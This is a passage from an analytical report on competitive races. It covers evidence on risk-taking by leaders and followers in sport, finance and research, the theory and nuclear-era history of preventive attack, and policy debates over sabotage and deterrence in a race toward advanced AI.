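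It is also unclear whether the small models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension mainly on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17%. A model that loses track of the state of the race can't be responding to its true position, even if its choices happen to fit that position.

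## Risk-taking by leaders and followers in sport, finance and research

Some real contests record both who is ahead and how much risk each competitor takes, and the rewards are far larger than an experimenter could offer. Weightlifting has unusually good records. Lifters get three attempts at each of two lifts, and their best successful attempt at each counts towards the final score. A heavier weight adds more to the score, but the lift is more likely to fail. Lifters announce every weight publicly before trying it, so researchers can see how much risk they chose as well as whether the lift succeeded.

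### Weightlifters just outside the medals

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Stronger lifters rank higher and also announce heavier weights, so comparing different athletes would confuse the effect of rank with that of skill. They therefore compared each athlete with the same athlete at other stages of the same competition. Ranks change a lot as lifts succeed and fail, and an athlete's best and worst ranks within a competition were 6.4 places apart on average.

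The table shows how much more weight an athlete announced in each position than when in first place, after allowing for the previous announcement and whether that lift succeeded.

| Position before the attempt | Extra weight announced (kg) |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 |
| 3rd | 0.50 |
| 4th | 0.74 |
| 5th | 0.82 |
| 6th | 0.89 |
| 8th | 0.81 |
| 10th | 0.77 |
| 13th | 0.56 |

Risk-taking peaks at sixth place and then declines. Athletes ranked below seventeenth announce about as much weight as they do when leading. An athlete's rank depends partly on the weights they chose earlier. When Genakos and Pagliero corrected for this, the extra weight announced at sixth place rose to at least 1.8 kg, about half the usual increase between attempts.

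So the peak is near the leaders, but not immediately behind them. It is also quite flat, and the differences between fifth and ninth place are too small to say exactly where it lies. The two largest jumps between neighbouring positions are from first to second and from third to fourth. The jump from third to fourth fits the prizes, because third is the lowest place that earns a medal, so a lifter there has something to protect despite being behind two others.

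Athletes' distance from their rivals mattered as well as their rank. Compared with athletes who had close rivals on both sides, those close behind the rival above and far ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg more, while those far behind the rival above and just ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg less. This is good evidence that followers respond to how much they could gain or lose from a gamble.

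The added risk was small, however. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so the extra 1.8 kg lowered it by about 2. Being in the lead mattered more. At any given weight, an athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Leaders therefore took less risk but still failed more often. Genakos and Pagliero think the most likely reason is psychological pressure, and allowing for tiredness barely changed the result. No one knows whether anything similar happens in a large AI company, but a leader that chooses to be careful will not necessarily have fewer accidents.

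### Fund managers who are losing at mid-year

Managers of mutual funds, which pool money from many investors, compete to rank at the top each year. The best performers attract a disproportionate share of new money, and managers earn fees on the money they invest. A manager who is doing badly at mid-year could therefore gain a lot from a lucky bet and lose comparatively little from an unlucky one.

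Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, compared how risk changed within each year in 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991. They measured risk by volatility, or how much a fund's returns vary. Funds that were losing at mid-year raised their volatility more than those that were winning. In an account for the magazine strategy+business, they added that the pattern was much stronger in the last few years of the study, after the press had begun to give more attention to rankings.

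*Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) repeated the analysis with daily instead of monthly returns, and the difference between winners and losers disappeared. The monthly estimates of volatility were biased because each day's return was correlated with those of the days before it.

Even where leaders and followers take different amounts of risk, the difference does not show whether followers became bolder or leaders became more cautious. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, argue that it is the leader who adjusts. In their model, the competitor with the highest total return after two periods wins the whole prize. If there are only two competitors, the one ahead after the first period always stops taking risks, and the other takes as much risk as possible. With three or more, everyone takes the maximum risk in the first period. The followers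 continue to do so in the second, and the leader stops only if its lead is large enough.

A leader with more rivals needs a bigger lead before it plays safe, because one of them is more likely to get lucky. The model's equations imply that, if all the followers are level with each other, a leader with two followers plays safe once its lead is above about 0.5 standard deviations of what a follower might gain or lose in the second period. With nine followers, it needs a lead of about 1.4 standard deviations.

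Chen and colleagues tested this on daily data from 1999 to 2022, comparing funds with others of the same investment style. Funds in the top fifth at mid-year cut their annualised volatility by 0.42% relative to those in the middle. Funds with larger leads cut volatility more, as the model predicts, and a fund 10% ahead of the bottom of the leading group cut its volatility by 6.31%. Leaders also made larger cuts when the comparison began later in the year.

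Trailing funds also cut their volatility relative to mid-ranked funds, by 0.34%, which the model does not predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that the trailing funds' managers were afraid of being fired. *Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences* gives a similar explanation for why mid-year winners among British funds raised their risk more than losers did when markets were falling. In a theoretical model by Basak, where funds cannot bet on prices falling, mid-year winners also choose more volatile investments than losers.

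The evidence from funds therefore weakly supports the idea that being behind makes people take more risks. It much more strongly supports the claim that a comfortable lead makes people careful, and it suggests that a follower who could lose a job or a business may become careful too.

### Disk-drive makers that trailed the leader

Companies in a technology race resemble AI developers more than athletes do. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) examined makers of computer disk drives and found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. The study controlled for technological opportunity, financial constraints, and firms entering or leaving the industry. These controls address some alternative explanations, such as a follower innovating because the next improvement was easy to make, but they cannot separate position from ability as cleanly as comparing the same athlete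 in different positions.

The pattern agrees with earlier theoretical work by the economist Jennifer Reinganum and counts against a strong discouragement effect. Lerner found that the pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use, which makes sense if followers innovate because they compete for customers.

But innovating more is different from taking more risk. A follower might innovate by spending more on research, copying the leader or releasing a drive before it is reliable, and only the last resembles cutting corners on safety. Lerner's result is better evidence that followers keep trying than that they become reckless.

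### Haste in structural biology

Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) comes closest to measuring corner-cutting in research. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure's precision and fit to the experimental data. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into a quality index. They also used the time between collecting the data and depositing the structure as a partial measure of how long a team had worked.

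The researchers could not observe how much competition a team expected, so they estimated each project's potential instead. They predicted how often other scientists would cite a protein structure, using facts known in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished structures at the 90th percentile about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

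Work on important proteins might be worse because they are harder to study or attract careless scientists. Controlling for protein size reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth, and the difference was still about 0.5 standard deviations among projects led by the same scientist. Hill and Stein also examined publicly funded teams whose mission was to cover as many proteins as possible, and which published only about a fifth of their structures. The quality of these teams' work fell less steeply as potential rose. If important proteins are equally hard for everyone, the extra decline among other teams comes from competition, which would put its effect at 0.4 standard deviations.

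However, structures that had actually been in a race were hardly any worse than the others, with a difference of 0.018 standard deviations that could easily be zero. Hill and Stein reply that a race is a poor measure of the competition scientists feared, since a team may hurry because of a rival that never appears. That is reasonable, but their conclusion then depends heavily on using potential as a proxy for competition.

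A survey experiment avoids this problem. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that a rival almost certainly wasn't. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Among 8,237 researchers across a range of sciences, the threat of a rival shortened the expected time in every field.

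The effect on care was much smaller. An index of six precautions, including repeating key experiments and checking code, fell by 3.4% among the structural biologists. Either they expected to save most of the time in other ways, perhaps by putting aside other projects, or they were reluctant to admit how much checking they would skip. People may be able to work faster with less loss of care than most models of an AI race assume.

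None of this evidence distinguishes leaders from followers. In Hill and Stein's model, neither scientist knows when the other started, so neither can tell who is ahead, and both hurry equally. Their data measure how intense the competition was, but not which team was behind when it decided how careful to be. The finding therefore fits a race in which AI companies hide their progress from each other and all of them hurry, including the leader, which doesn't know it is ahead.

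### Close and distant followers

Several of the earlier models predict that followers take extra risks when they are close behind but not when they are far behind. The weightlifting results fit this prediction well, and they come from the study that best separates the effects of position and skill. A lifter has no running costs to save by quitting, so a lifter who is far behind keeps competing but stops taking extra risks.

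The newer fund data show a similar pattern, with funds at the top and bottom taking less risk than those in the middle. The match may be partly accidental, because distant followers in the models hold back when a gamble is unlikely to win, while fund managers may hold back because they fear for their jobs. A new technique that let stragglers leap ahead would make the followers in the models more likely to gamble, but it might have less effect on a follower that fears further losses.

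Lerner compared the leader with the firms behind it, so the results do not show whether close followers innovate more than distant ones.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A leading weightlifter's best successful lift still counts after a later failure, and a leading fund that stops taking risks keeps the returns it has already made that year. A leading AI company that slows down can lose its lead because its rivals continue to improve. The caution of leading funds is therefore weak evidence that a leading AI company will be cautious.

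These contests also have fixed rules. Lifters know how many attempts remain, and fund managers know when the year ends. Leading funds reduced risk more as the end of the year approached, but nobody in the AI race knows how close the finish is, or whether there is one. Lifters also can't steal a rival's strength, and the rules forbid damaging a rival's equipment, so the data can't show whether a desperate follower would turn to theft or sabotage.

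In most of these contests, the competitor that takes a risk suffers most of the harm if the risk goes badly. A lifter who fails a lift loses one attempt and perhaps a medal. But a fund manager's bad bet also loses investors' money, and a hastily solved protein structure creates work for other scientists. Hill and Stein found that later teams eventually recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, mostly by repeating the work from scratch, and they estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Nobody could repair a large enough AI disaster by redoing the work.

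Scientists can also survive losing a race. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. Their papers received 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). If scientists hurry to avoid a loss of this size, AI companies that expect the winner to take nearly everything might hurry more. This fits Hill and Stein's model, in which scientists spend less time on a project when the gap between the first and second prizes is larger. However, a scientist who rushes risks only a poor paper, while an AI developer that causes a disaster could be among its victims. Larger stakes therefore give developers more reason both to hurry and to be careful, and data from sport, finance and biology cannot show which effect is stronger.

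## Theory and history of attacks meant to stop a rival's rise

Unlike weightlifters and fund managers, who compete under enforced rules, a state that sees a rival growing stronger can try to halt the rise by force, and nobody can reliably prevent the attack. Political scientists have a fairly precise theory of when such an attack makes sense. The theory can be tested on cases from the nuclear age, including several in which a state seriously considered attacking but held back.

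### Why a state that expects to decline may fight now

War is so destructive that two states can nearly always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which is that a rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Once it is stronger, it will want better terms than a deal that is fair today would give it, and nobody will be able to hold it to that deal.

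Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, has a version simple enough to work through by hand. Two states share something worth 1 a year, such as the income from a territory. Either can start a war, and the winner keeps everything from then on, but the war permanently destroys a share w of its value. Suppose that w is 0.2, and that the rising state would win a war today with a chance of 30%, which will jump to 70% next year. (These numbers are invented.)

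If the declining state fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning 0.8 a year, for an average of 0.56. If it waits, the rising state will be able to get 0.56 by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves the declining state 0.44, so it fights now. Both states would do better with a permanent split of 0.65 to 0.35 in favour of the declining state, because the rising state can expect only 0.24 from a war today. The rising state would accept that deal now but demand a new one next year. Even if it handed over everything this year as compensation, that would not make up for the declining state's smaller share over the many years that follow.

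| Rising state's chance of winning, now and later | Share that war destroys | Declining state's yearly income if it fights now | Its later income if it keeps the peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, then 70% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.44 | Fight |
| 30%, then 50% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.60 | Peace |
| 30%, then 70% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.58 | Peace |

For states that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, the declining state fights if

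(shift in the chance of winning) × (1 − w) > w.

When war destroys 20% of what is at stake, the shift has to be larger than 25 percentage points. When it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough.

Speed also matters, because a slower shift gives the rising state more time to make generous concessions while it is still weak. Suppose both states value each year 5% less than the one before. In Powell's model, a steady shift from 30% to 70% then leads to war if it takes four years but not if it takes five, since five years of concessions are just enough to compensate the declining state for the worse terms that follow.

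A rising state can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon points out that European powers that gained territory were often expected to let their rivals make gains too, and he reads this custom as a way to remove the motive for attack. North Korea's nuclear programme led to a similar bargain. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that American officials were prepared to risk war over the programme in 1994, until an agreement ended the crisis. The agreement did not last, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

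A concession can make things worse if it strengthens the rival who receives it. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the Soviet Union then went to war with Finland. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

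The attack in the example is preventive, so the declining state need not expect its rival ever to attack. In Fearon's account, it attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. By contrast, a state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the other side is about to strike.

Fearon compares pre-emption to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell shows that the arithmetic is the same as before, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. If war destroys 20% of what is at stake, peace breaks down when striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

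Both motives can be present in a real crisis. In 1914 German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russia's army was growing and they feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Worries about who would strike first came late in the crisis. Fearon doubts that the preventive motive caused the war by itself, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

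The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, a list of wars leaves out every rising power that nobody attacked, so it can't show how often a rise leads to war.

### Who has the motive

This theory focuses on whether a state expects its power to grow or decline, and a state in any position can expect to decline. The usual example is a strong state watching a weaker one catch up. In a race for a new technology, the strong state is the leader, and it will lose its advantage if the follower succeeds.

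A laggard has the same motive if it expects the leader's next advance to leave it helpless. For example, a laggard might have a 40% chance of winning a war today but only a 5% chance once the leader has the new technology. If war destroys 20% of what is at stake, the laggard gets 0.32 a year by fighting now and 0.24 by waiting, so it fights. A state that expected its rival to reach superintelligence first could be in this position, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's argument to warn of war in that case. A leader that is confident of staying ahead has no preventive motive.

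By the same calculation, a very weak laggard would hold back. If its chance of winning today is only 20%, that chance cannot fall by more than 20 percentage points, which is less than the 25-point drop needed to make war worthwhile. Like the distant follower in the race models, it has too little to gain from a gamble. But if fighting destroyed only 5% of the value, a state with as little as a 6% chance of winning might have a reason to attack.

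### American restraint during the nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it expected to lose that position. The theory implies that it had a motive to attack the Soviet Union. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) found that the idea of preventive war was widespread among military planners, who saw no complete defence against bombers and concluded that it was best to strike first. In December 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini advised the country to redefine aggression so that it could attack before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, lost his post after recommending preventive war in an interview.

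Preventive war never became official policy. President Truman later wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile attributes the restraint partly to an ideal that America should never strike the first blow, and partly to uncertainty about what would justify an attack. *Historical Trends on Preemption* identifies moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason.

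An attack also looked dangerous and unlikely to work. American planners thought that the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will to fight and might even strengthen it. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes the American atomic monopoly as much weaker than it looked, with few weapons and weak means of delivering them.

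Many American officials thought they had plenty of time before the Soviet Union built a bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts. In late 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave estimates ranging from 5 to 20 years. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The first Soviet test came less than a year later. A leading state that plans to strike before its rival catches up needs to know roughly when that will happen, and the United States did not. The Soviet Union had reason to keep the United States uncertain. Before the test, Soviet officials hinted that they already had the secret of the bomb, which might deter an attack. After the test they kept quiet, because an announcement could have provoked an attack before they had built a stockpile.

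The monopoly is a weak test of the commitment problem because the theory predicts war only if the shift in power is large compared with the losses from fighting, and those losses looked very heavy. Moral objections also weighed against attacking, so the case can't show whether they would have prevented a reliable attack with few expected losses.

The argument for war became more urgent after the Soviet test. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case that the American lead in atomic weapons would never again be so great, so the United States would gain nothing by waiting. The government chose to arm instead. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack, and called for much larger forces to deter it.

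### What the monopoly gained the United States

The nuclear monopoly did not give the United States control over Soviet behaviour. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin for almost a year, starting in 1948, and built its own bomb. The most effective obstacle to the Soviet bomb that Gordin describes was peaceful. Groves had secretly arranged control of 97% of the world's known uranium, and the resulting shortage significantly slowed the Soviet project.

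Other states without the bomb have been just as willing to defy those that have it. In *Tempting Fate*, Avey counts 16 wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, compared with 19 between states that both lacked nuclear weapons. The totals are hard to compare, because there are far more pairs in which neither state has nuclear weapons, and the few nuclear states include great powers with global interests. But they do show that war can still happen when only one side has the bomb.

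Scholars dispute whether nuclear superiority helps a state get its way in a crisis. Preble and Ruiz (2026) reject the claim that it does in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*. Avey cites several studies that contradict them, including research by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that American nuclear advantages over the Soviet Union brought significant benefits in early Cold War crises. Avey himself takes a middle position, arguing that a weaker state can challenge a nuclear power if it avoids threatening anything vital enough to make a nuclear strike worthwhile. On this view, the American nuclear monopoly probably limited how far the Soviet Union would go over Berlin but did not prevent the challenge, which makes it a real advantage but much less than a decisive one.

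### American planning over China's bomb

In the early 1960s the United States again watched a rival approach the bomb, and this time it came closer to acting. President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the decade. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and considered sending commandos from Taiwan. In 1963 the administration asked for Soviet help against the Chinese programme, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused.

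Robert Johnson, a State Department official, made the best case against an attack. In 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. China would be within range of American weapons but unable to strike back at the United States, so it would probably stay cautious. In a second study, in April 1964, he wrote that an attack might miss important sites and would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. China might then rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

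Johnson was right to doubt the intelligence. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. Johnson himself thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was incomplete, although it was already producing material for the bomb.

President Lyndon Johnson decided against attacking alone. He faced an election, had no Soviet support and wanted to avoid a war with China. China tested its bomb in October 1964, and the aggression that Kennedy had feared did not follow. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and suggest that the bomb may have hastened the later improvement in US-Chinese relations.

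The case of China's nuclear program fits the theory better than the American nuclear monopoly does, because officials argued about the factors that matter in the theory. Kennedy believed the shift in power would be large, but Robert Johnson showed that it would probably be small and that stopping it would have serious drawbacks. Chance also played a part in the outcome. Kennedy died before Johnson finished his study of an attack, and nobody knows what Kennedy would have done.

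### Osirak and Iran

In 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Israel needed to hit only one site, and Fuhrmann reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israeli leaders thought that an Iraqi nuclear bomb could destroy their country. Powell's model predicts force under these conditions, when an attack would cause small losses and the expected shift in power is very large. But Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said that he feared annihilation, whereas the motive in Fearon's theory is fear of a worse bargain.

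The raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program, but by how much is still disputed. Ten years later, during the Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities but missed others, partly because it did not know they existed. An attack on a known site may lead a rival to build more sites and hide them better, as Robert Johnson had expected China to do.

Iran was a harder target because it had several important facilities, including enrichment plants at Natanz and Qom. Sabotage could slow the programme with less risk of war. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. The sabotage probably delayed Iran without removing the reason for an attack, and in June 2025 the United States and Israel openly bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

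### Haste by states that were, or thought they were, behind

A state that is behind can also respond by hurrying. Stalin forced the Soviet economy to concentrate on the bomb, taking resources from a poor and war-damaged population, and Gordin thinks this is what American forecasters failed to foresee. The programme's safety record was terrible. From 1949 the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. Many of the plant's early workers developed radiation sickness.

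Being behind may not explain this, since a dictatorship that cared little about its workers might have behaved much the same while ahead. The American plutonium plant at Hanford also released large amounts of radioactive iodine in its early years. The United States built Hanford during the war, when it thought it was racing Germany. It did not know that it was far ahead of the German project, which failed.

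In the missile race of the late 1950s, described earlier, Americans made a similar mistake and rushed to close a missile gap that did not exist. A decade before, officials had felt little urgency because they underestimated Soviet progress on the bomb. Both reactions depended on what Americans believed about the gap between the two countries rather than on its actual size. The same would be true of a preventive attack, so a state could go to war over a decline that was not happening.

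Both mistakes led the United States to build more weapons, but not to attack anyone. This was a safer response to a feared decline than war, although the missile build-up put the Soviet Union behind and gave it a real reason to worry.

### How often states attack nuclear programmes

Famous cases are a poor guide to how common such attacks are. In a wider survey, Fuhrmann found that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times between 1941 and about 2012. Most of these attacks took place during wars that had already begun. In 1942 British commandos tried to destroy a heavy-water plant in Norway that the Allies considered essential to the German bomb project. Allied bombers and saboteurs attacked it again over the next two years. During the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, Iran slightly damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Iraq repeatedly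 bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr.

States considered many other attacks that they did not carry out. India planned to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and called off one raid at the last minute. The Soviet Union considered attacking nuclear sites in China in 1969 and in South Africa in the 1970s.

In peacetime, the attacker has usually been the state that was ahead. In the strikes outside a full-scale war in Fuhrmann's survey, Israel attacked Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States, once with Britain, attacked Iraq in the 1990s. In every case a nuclear-armed state attacked one without nuclear weapons. States that were behind have planned or tried similar attacks with less success. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967 but never did, and the missiles that Iraq fired at it in 1991 missed. The best example of a successful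 attack by states that feared they were behind is the wartime raids in Norway, but those states were already fighting Germany, so the raids did not risk starting a war.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested what makes attacks more likely, using every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. Attacks were more likely if the two states had fought before, if the one seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were far apart. The estimate for past fighting was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is quite uncertain. Fox and colleagues (2020) reproduced this estimate from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not show that past fighting causes attacks. The results suggest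 that enmity matters a great deal. Israel, for example, left Algeria's nuclear facilities alone.

In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. Yet such fears helped to stop the United States from attacking China and North Korea, and India from attacking Pakistan. This may be partly because the data include attacks that states only considered. A state that drew up plans but then dropped them for fear of the consequences still counts as having been willing to consider an attack.

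The data probably also omit some abandoned plans, because governments keep plans for attack secret. The American plans against China became known only because officials declassified them decades later. Some of the attacks in the data may have had little to do with prevention. Iraq bombed Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against economic targets, and might have done so even if it had not feared an Iranian bomb.

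## Assessments and simulations of attack and sabotage over advanced AI

As far as the public record shows, no state has attacked another's AI projects to stop it from reaching AGI, so strategists have had to reason from the nuclear cases, build simple games and ask people to act out a crisis. Even a country with no hope of winning the AI race can attack data centres, as Iran did in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. But that war had other causes, and nobody knows whether a government would start one to destroy a rival's AI.

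### When leaders would be most tempted to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory of preventive attack to AGI. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI lists its four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that a state expects;
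- how well the different ways of preventing it would work;
- what they would cost;
- whether the state thinks that conflict with its rival is inevitable.

The danger of attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. In Powell's model, leaders with these beliefs expect a shift in power too large and rapid for concessions to offset. If the advantage also lasts, the loser cannot expect to recover later. A government that expected to copy AGI within a year would have less reason to risk war, because its disadvantage would be brief.

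Burdette and Demelash think the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, which makes the leader the more likely attacker. This may be because a laggard that attacked before AGI existed would be fighting a strong rival over a technology whose effects it could only guess. A state that already had AGI would know more about what it stood to lose, and might expect AGI to help it win easily. Most peacetime raids on nuclear programmes also came from the state that was ahead. But the United States had this motive during its nuclear monopoly and did not attack.

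China might not want to stop an American project. In RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of it. They would then have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to sabotage them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

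A race could make war more likely even if nobody plans a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues expect it to raise the chance that a crisis over Taiwan becomes a war, although they think AGI's wider effects on international relations are very hard to predict. Mueller points out that in such a war, either side might strike the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, regardless of what the attacker believed about AGI.

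### Whether AGI could cancel nuclear deterrence

The case for a preventive attack depends on AGI causing a very large shift in power. Fearon, whose account of the commitment problem underlies much of this work, doubts that AGI could cause such a shift between nuclear-armed states. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that a state with AGI could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying its rival's nuclear weapons before they could launch or by building a nearly perfect defence against them.

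To disarm its rival, the state would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile and hit them all at about the same time. Such an attack has thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. As an illustration (the numbers are not Fearon's), if it had 1,000 essential steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only 37% of the time. A real plan could survive some failures, but a single missed submarine could still destroy several cities.

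Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. The rival could add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its weapons in other ways. Russia, for instance, has been developing an autonomous nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

Fearon compares a conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which strength and skill decide, and a conflict between nuclear states to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could lose the AI race and remain safe from conquest. It would then have much less reason to attack the leader, and less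 reason to cut corners to catch up.

Some dangers remain even on this view. AGI might help a state seize territory that its rival doesn't consider vital, and Fearon mentions that China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Even a small improvement in one side's ability to strike first could push the other into costly and risky countermeasures. He also has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or extort the people who control nuclear weapons.

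Leaders may also disagree with Fearon about what AGI can do, and they will act on their own beliefs. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that a state might feel forced to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. A ruling party safe from invasion could still fear economic dependence or subversion, and Fearon expects AGI to make subversion worse.

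### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known prediction that laggards will use sabotage is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

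*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, restates the argument as a chain of predictions. If China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it, China will sabotage the American project or threaten to. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war, so it will not build superintelligence alone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that China has a 70% chance of being alarmed, that it acts 70% of the time if it is, and that the United States then backs down 70% of the time. All three happen only 34% of the time. There is a 51% chance that China is not alarmed or does nothing, in which case the United States carries on. In the remaining 15% of cases, China acts and the United States refuses to back down, which could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. Doubt about the last step therefore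 matters more than equal doubt about either of the others.

IAPS also separates the prediction that states will make such threats from a recommendation that often accompanies it, that the two countries should raise their capabilities slowly together while each remains able to sabotage the other. A person could accept the prediction without wanting to base a policy on such threats.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that threats of sabotage may be the default, and adds that a state might also make them because it fears its rival will build AI that nobody can control. A leader could sabotage a careless laggard for this reason, so the motive does not depend on being behind. Such a system is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it, and critics of MAIM doubt both conditions.

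#### Whether rivals could see a dangerous project

A large data centre is easy to find, but outsiders can't tell from its size what its computers are training. In the RAND collection, Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble judging how quickly a state is approaching AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI are often so alike that checking on a rival would mean prying into its economic and military secrets. American intelligence was often wrong about nuclear programmes, even though they need much more distinctive facilities than AI does. A state that is behind in AI might overlook the decisive project and lose anyway, or attack an ordinary commercial product by mistake.

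Sarah Kreps, also in the collection, sees a long period of such uncertainty as the main danger and thinks a faster, more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages corner-cutting. Both could be right, in which case a faster race would make war less likely and accidents more likely.

The rivals would also need a shared idea of what counts as a bid for dominance. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually from one model to the next. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM has no obvious threshold, that it relies on uncertain intelligence and that its threat is not credible. Mueller explains that an explicit threshold lets a rival safely go right up to it, while a vaguer threat might keep the rival further away. However, a vague threshold is easier to cross by mistake.

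#### Whether sabotage would work and last

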